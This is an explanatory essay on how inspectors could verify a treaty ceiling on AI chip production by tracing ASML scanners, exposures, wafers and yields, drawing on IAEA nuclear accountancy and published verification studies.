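Inspectors could check compliance with a ceiling on AI chips by following the records from ASML's factory to the finished processor, counting scanners, exposures, wafers and chips. The scanner count would be nearly exact, but the chip count would be much rougher because only the fab knows its yield. If inspectors knew the yield only to within 20 percentage points, a fab that processed 100,000 wafers a year could hide nearly three million H100-equivalents.

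### Five sets of records

Inspectors would start with ASML's delivery records, which give each scanner's serial number, its buyer and the fab where ASML's engineers assembled it. They could then use service records to tell which scanners are running, because a scanner that keeps using up droplet generators and collector mirrors is almost certainly printing wafers. They could also compare the delivery records with the export licences held by Dutch officials to check for deliveries that ASML had left out.

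Next, they would match ASML's serial numbers to the register that chipmakers file. Each number should appear once in each list, beside the same site. A treaty should register connected buildings as a single site. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge, with an overhead track that carries wafers between them. They work as one fab, but American regulators treat them as two and have blacklisted only one.

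The third step is to visit the scanners. The world's EUV scanners are at perhaps 20 sites, so inspectors could see every machine each year rather than a sample. They would read the serial number and watch the scanner expose wafers. Between visits they could use sealed cameras or data sent from the machine, though such data show that a scanner is running without proving where it is. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adds two checks from nuclear inspections: comparing the building with its plans to find hidden rooms, and watching the gates for undeclared machines or chips.

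Inspectors would then compare exposures with declared wafers. Suppose a fab's ten scanners log 4 million exposures in a year, and the fab declares 180,000 wafers with 20 EUV exposures each. Those wafers account for 3.6 million exposures. The other 400,000 could come from test wafers, wafers stripped and reprinted after a fault, or 20,000 undeclared wafers. The logs also identify the mask used for each exposure, which would help distinguish these cases. But the fab keeps the logs and could alter them, so Baker suggests installing instruments on the machines or their power supply. Commercial data are little help because, according to the OECD, the two main datasets on fab capacity don't divide a fab's wafers between technologies such as logic and memory.

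Last, they would compare the wafers with the chips that designers and packaging firms report. Memory makers' sales offer a partial cross-check, since each Rubin processor needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. This check would miss the Huawei processors that use slower memory.

All of these records contain trade secrets:

| Record | Who holds it | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries and service | ASML, Dutch officials | Customers' plans to expand, how often machines fail |
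| Register of scanners | Chipmakers | Each company's capacity |
| Visits and camera images | Inspectors | The fab's layout and its other equipment |
| Exposure logs | Chipmakers | How many EUV layers a process uses |
| Wafer counts and test results | Chipmakers | Yields, and so costs |
| Chip sales | Designers, packaging firms, memory makers | Customers, volumes and prices |

TSMC would worry most about the exposure logs and test results, which could help SMIC if a Chinese inspector saw them. One solution is to make the comparison inside the fab, on a computer that both sides have examined and that reports only the size of any discrepancy. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose similar computers for testing confidential AI models. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* recommends neutral verifiers and ways to share data while protecting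 secrets. The computer would work well as long as the numbers agreed, but after a large discrepancy, someone from outside the company would have to read the records.

### How nuclear inspectors balance the books

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and its main method, material accountancy, resembles a shop's stocktaking. Inspectors work out how much material a plant should have and compare that with what they find. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* gives the formula:

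MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

MUF is the material unaccounted for. PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what the plant added, Y is what it removed, and PE is the stock that inspectors find at the end.

MUF should be zero in a plant that handles separate items, such as sealed fuel rods, and any other result needs an explanation. In a plant that handles powders or liquids, MUF is almost never zero, because every measurement is slightly wrong and some material sticks to the pipes. Nuclear Engineering International puts measurement uncertainty at 1 to 10 per cent for instruments that measure material without taking a sample, and 0.1 to 1 per cent for chemical analysis in a laboratory.

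The IAEA judges these errors against a "significant quantity". The agency's glossary, as reproduced by the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, defines this as roughly the amount of material from which somemight make a bomb, allowing for losses along the way. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. The agency also has goals for the speed and probability of detecting a diversion, and for the rate of false alarms. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA's advisers proposed the first numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency accepted them on that basis.

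These goals are hard to meet at large plants. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisits an argument by Marvin Miller of MIT that the IAEA should still treat the goals as a standard to meet, partly because they would push national authorities to keep accounts strict enough to deter theft by insiders.

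Each wafer is a separate item with its own number, so a fab's wafer account should balance exactly. Suppose a fab begins the year with 25,000 wafers in process, starts another 100,000, finishes 96,000, and scraps 3,000. It should then have 26,000 in process. If inspectors count only 25,800, then 200 wafers are missing. At 70 to 120 H100-equivalents per wafer of Rubin chips, those wafers would amount to 14,000 to 24,000 H100-equivalents.

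The parties would need their own significant quantity. If they set it at 100,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to detect the loss of 800 to 1,400 wafers. They would have to do so within weeks, before the chips were packaged and installed, so an annual count would be too slow.

### How much an uncertain yield can hide

Chips are harder to account for than wafers, because the expected number of working dies depends on the yield. A fab that declares 100,000 wafers with 60 large dies on each has printed 6 million dies. Suppose its records show 3.2 million working dies going to packaging. If the yield is 60 per cent, there should be 3.6 million, so 400,000 are missing. But a yield of about 53 per cent would explain the same figures without any cheating.

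Inspectors' conclusions depend on how well they know the yield. The last two columns of the table show the most a fab could divert without reporting an implausible yield. The conversion assumes 95 per cent of dies survive packaging, each processor contains two dies, and each processor is equivalent to five H100s.

| Yield range | Good dies expected | Is 3.2 million plausible? | Dies a fab could hide | H100-equivalents |
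|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70 per cent | 3.0–4.2 million | Yes | 1.2 million | 2.9 million |
| 55–65 per cent | 3.3–3.9 million | No, at least 100,000 short | 600,000 | 1.4 million |
| 59–61 per cent | 3.54–3.66 million | No, at least 340,000 short | 120,000 | 290,000 |

In the first row, a fab with a true yield of 70 per cent could report 50 per cent and keep the unreported dies. Inspectors could be sure of catching a diversion only if it exceeded 1.2 million dies, a third of what the fab would make at a yield of 60 per cent. If every fab under the 68-million ceiling had the same uncertainty, together they could hide about 23 million H100-equivalents. Even the uncertainty in the last row would allow a diversion of almost three times the significant quantity of 100,000.

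Yields also start low on a new process and rise as engineers find the causes of defects, so a range that was right in January may be too low by June. A fab could exploit this by reporting its improvement a few months late. Inspectors would therefore need recent yields for each product, and published industry-wide estimates would be almost useless.

Fabs already have better evidence. They test every die before packaging and store a map of the good and bad ones on each wafer. Inspectors could choose wafers at random and have them tested again. They could also check the sticky film that holds the dies after cutting. A machine lifts the good dies off this film and leaves the failures behind. If a fab reported 32 good dies from a wafer but took 36, the film would have 36 gaps. If the fab did this on one wafer in 20, a random check of 60 films would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. To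 avoid detection, the fab would have to fill the gaps with dead dies or swap the films, and more of its employees would then know about the fraud.

With checks like these, accounting for dies would be more like counting fuel rods than measuring powder. But somebody would have to store the films and guard the test machines, often at a packaging firm in another country.

### Cheating that scanner records would miss

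The simplest fraud is to declare AI chips as something else. A log of exposures can't reveal this, because the same scanners print both kinds, and the chips' outward appearance doesn't help much either. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests working out a chip's performance by examining its design or taking apart a finished chip. It also proposes enlisting the three main suppliers of chip-design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, to detect forbidden designs before any fab prints them. Staff could also reveal the fraud. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's mask normally takes several levels of approval, so many people would know about it.

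Scanner records also can't show whether correctly declared gaming chips are later used for AI. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s, so three million cards sold to gamers would match about a million H100s if someone collected them in data centres. Such clusters would be inefficient because gaming cards exchange data slowly.

ASML's records are much better at exposing an undeclared fab, if the fab uses ASML's scanners. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring AI training, Shavit expected countries to detect each other's new fabs through the supply of lithography equipment. A state could still report an old scanner as scrapped and move it to a secret fab, so inspectors should watch owners dismantle their old scanners. A secret fab with Chinese-made DUV scanners would not appear in ASML's records.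 Satellite images, electricity use and purchases of wafers and chemicals might reveal it, and inspectors would then need the right to visit at short notice. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that even a small covert fab would be larger and easier to find than a hidden data centre of the same significance.

Home-built EUV scanners are harder to track because no outside company has a list of them. Their owner would need mask blanks and resist, so unusual orders placed with Japanese suppliers would be one clue. Analysts who take chips apart could also find patterns finer than the declared machines can print. The first public account of the Shenzhen prototype came from people who knew about the project, and informants may well be the first to reveal a production machine too.

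The IAEA's history supports that expectation. Its older system concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly failed to find secret ones. Baker counts four countries where the agency investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. It learned of the sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers after the country's defeat in the Gulf War. Later agreements gave inspectors wider access and cut the notice they must give for some visits to declared sites from 24 hours to two. A scanner treaty that allowed visits only to registered fabs would have the same weakness as the IAEA's older system.

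Smuggling is different because it happens after the chips have been counted. It can give a state more than its share of chips without raising the world's total above a production ceiling. Scanner records cover only what happens inside the fab, so they can't show where a chip went afterward. Ansari notes that export controls have the same weakness, since they depend on regulators detecting sales through third countries but provide no means of doing so.

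In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) divide the problem into three questions: whether the chips are still where they should be, whether the buyer is legitimate, and whether anyone is using the chips for a prohibited purpose. They look for methods that could be in place within about a year, and consider which checks officials, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out. Baker and colleagues propose checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Under Shavit's scheme, the last recorded holder would be responsible for any missing chips, so every company in the chain would have a reason to keep good records.

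Satellites can find smuggled chips only where many are kept together. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite surveillance is reliable for data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, but may fail for smaller ones. A smuggler with 100,000 H100-equivalents could spread them over a few dozen smaller buildings.

### What verification studies conclude about fabs

Published studies suggest that counting chips at the fab is fairly feasible. Shavit thought monitoring production lines might be a relatively straightforward way to establish how many advanced chips the world makes. In 2023 fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips at 14 nm or below, the level he considered efficient for AI training. *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, the notes to a draft treaty article from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, also argues that monitoring is feasible because the supply chain is narrow.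 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using inspectors, cameras and employee interviews to confirm a fab's capacity and look for unauthorised production.

The optimism is justified for scanners and wafers but less so for finished chips, because knowing which few factories exist is not enough to know their yields.

Baker's 2023 study, the most specific about cheating at fabs, finds that the strongest inspection system for each kind of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, although few states are known to have attempted a serious violation. Each of these systems replaced a weaker one, which is a good reason to begin with a register of scanners and add the more intrusive checks on yield later. However, a treaty with a binding ceiling would need those checks from its first year.

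The 2025 study by Baker and colleagues draws on published work and 18 interviews, and deals mainly with how data centres use their chips. It describes six layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

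The first three need substantial research before rival states could trust them. The other three could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its accomplices carefully. Any of these three could also help at a fab, where a large fraud would involve many engineers.

Limits on quantity are easier to verify than limits on use. Baker and colleagues note that verifying a cap on the computing power someone owns requires only declarations and a search for hidden chips, whereas verifying a rule about training also requires knowing how the chips have been used. A production ceiling has the same advantage as an ownership cap. They also warn that a cheater will target the weakest check, so perfect scanner records would add little if nobody examined yields.

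For ambiguous evidence, such as the 400,000 missing dies, they suggest increasingly severe responses. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the facility more closely, and then ask for access they don't normally have. In an extreme case they could demand a pause, which would be very expensive for a fab because wafers left waiting between steps can spoil. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is stricter and would halt AI chip production at any facility without acceptable monitoring. That rule would give fab owners a strong reason to cooperate, but it would also let inspectors do great damage by withholding approval.

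### Switching scanners off remotely

In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable its EUV scanners if China invaded Taiwan. ASML had assured Dutch officials of this after American officials privately raised concerns, according to NL Times' *ASML can remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan* (2024). TNW (2024) reported that the shutdown could work through the software updates the machines need during maintenance. Bloomberg's report relies on anonymous sources, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry all declined to comment, according to the Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*. A remote shutdown is plausible because software controls every part of a scanner, but it is unclear how quickly it would take effect or whether the owner could reverse it.

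Disabling a scanner can enforce a treaty, but it can't establish whether anyone has broken one. The IAEA separates these tasks by verifying compliance itself and referring serious cases to the United Nations Security Council. If ASML sent a command to disable a scanner, somebody would also have to confirm that the machine had stopped. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a whole fab has shut down. To confirm that a few scanners in a busy fab had stopped, inspectors would need a meter on each machine.

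A remote switch could make verification harder. A chipmaker that feared a shutdown might cut its scanners off from outside networks and delay updates, and inspectors would lose the data the machines send them. Baker and colleagues warn about tools that both verify and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of them. The parties could also send inspection data over a one-way link, which physically can't carry commands back to the scanner.
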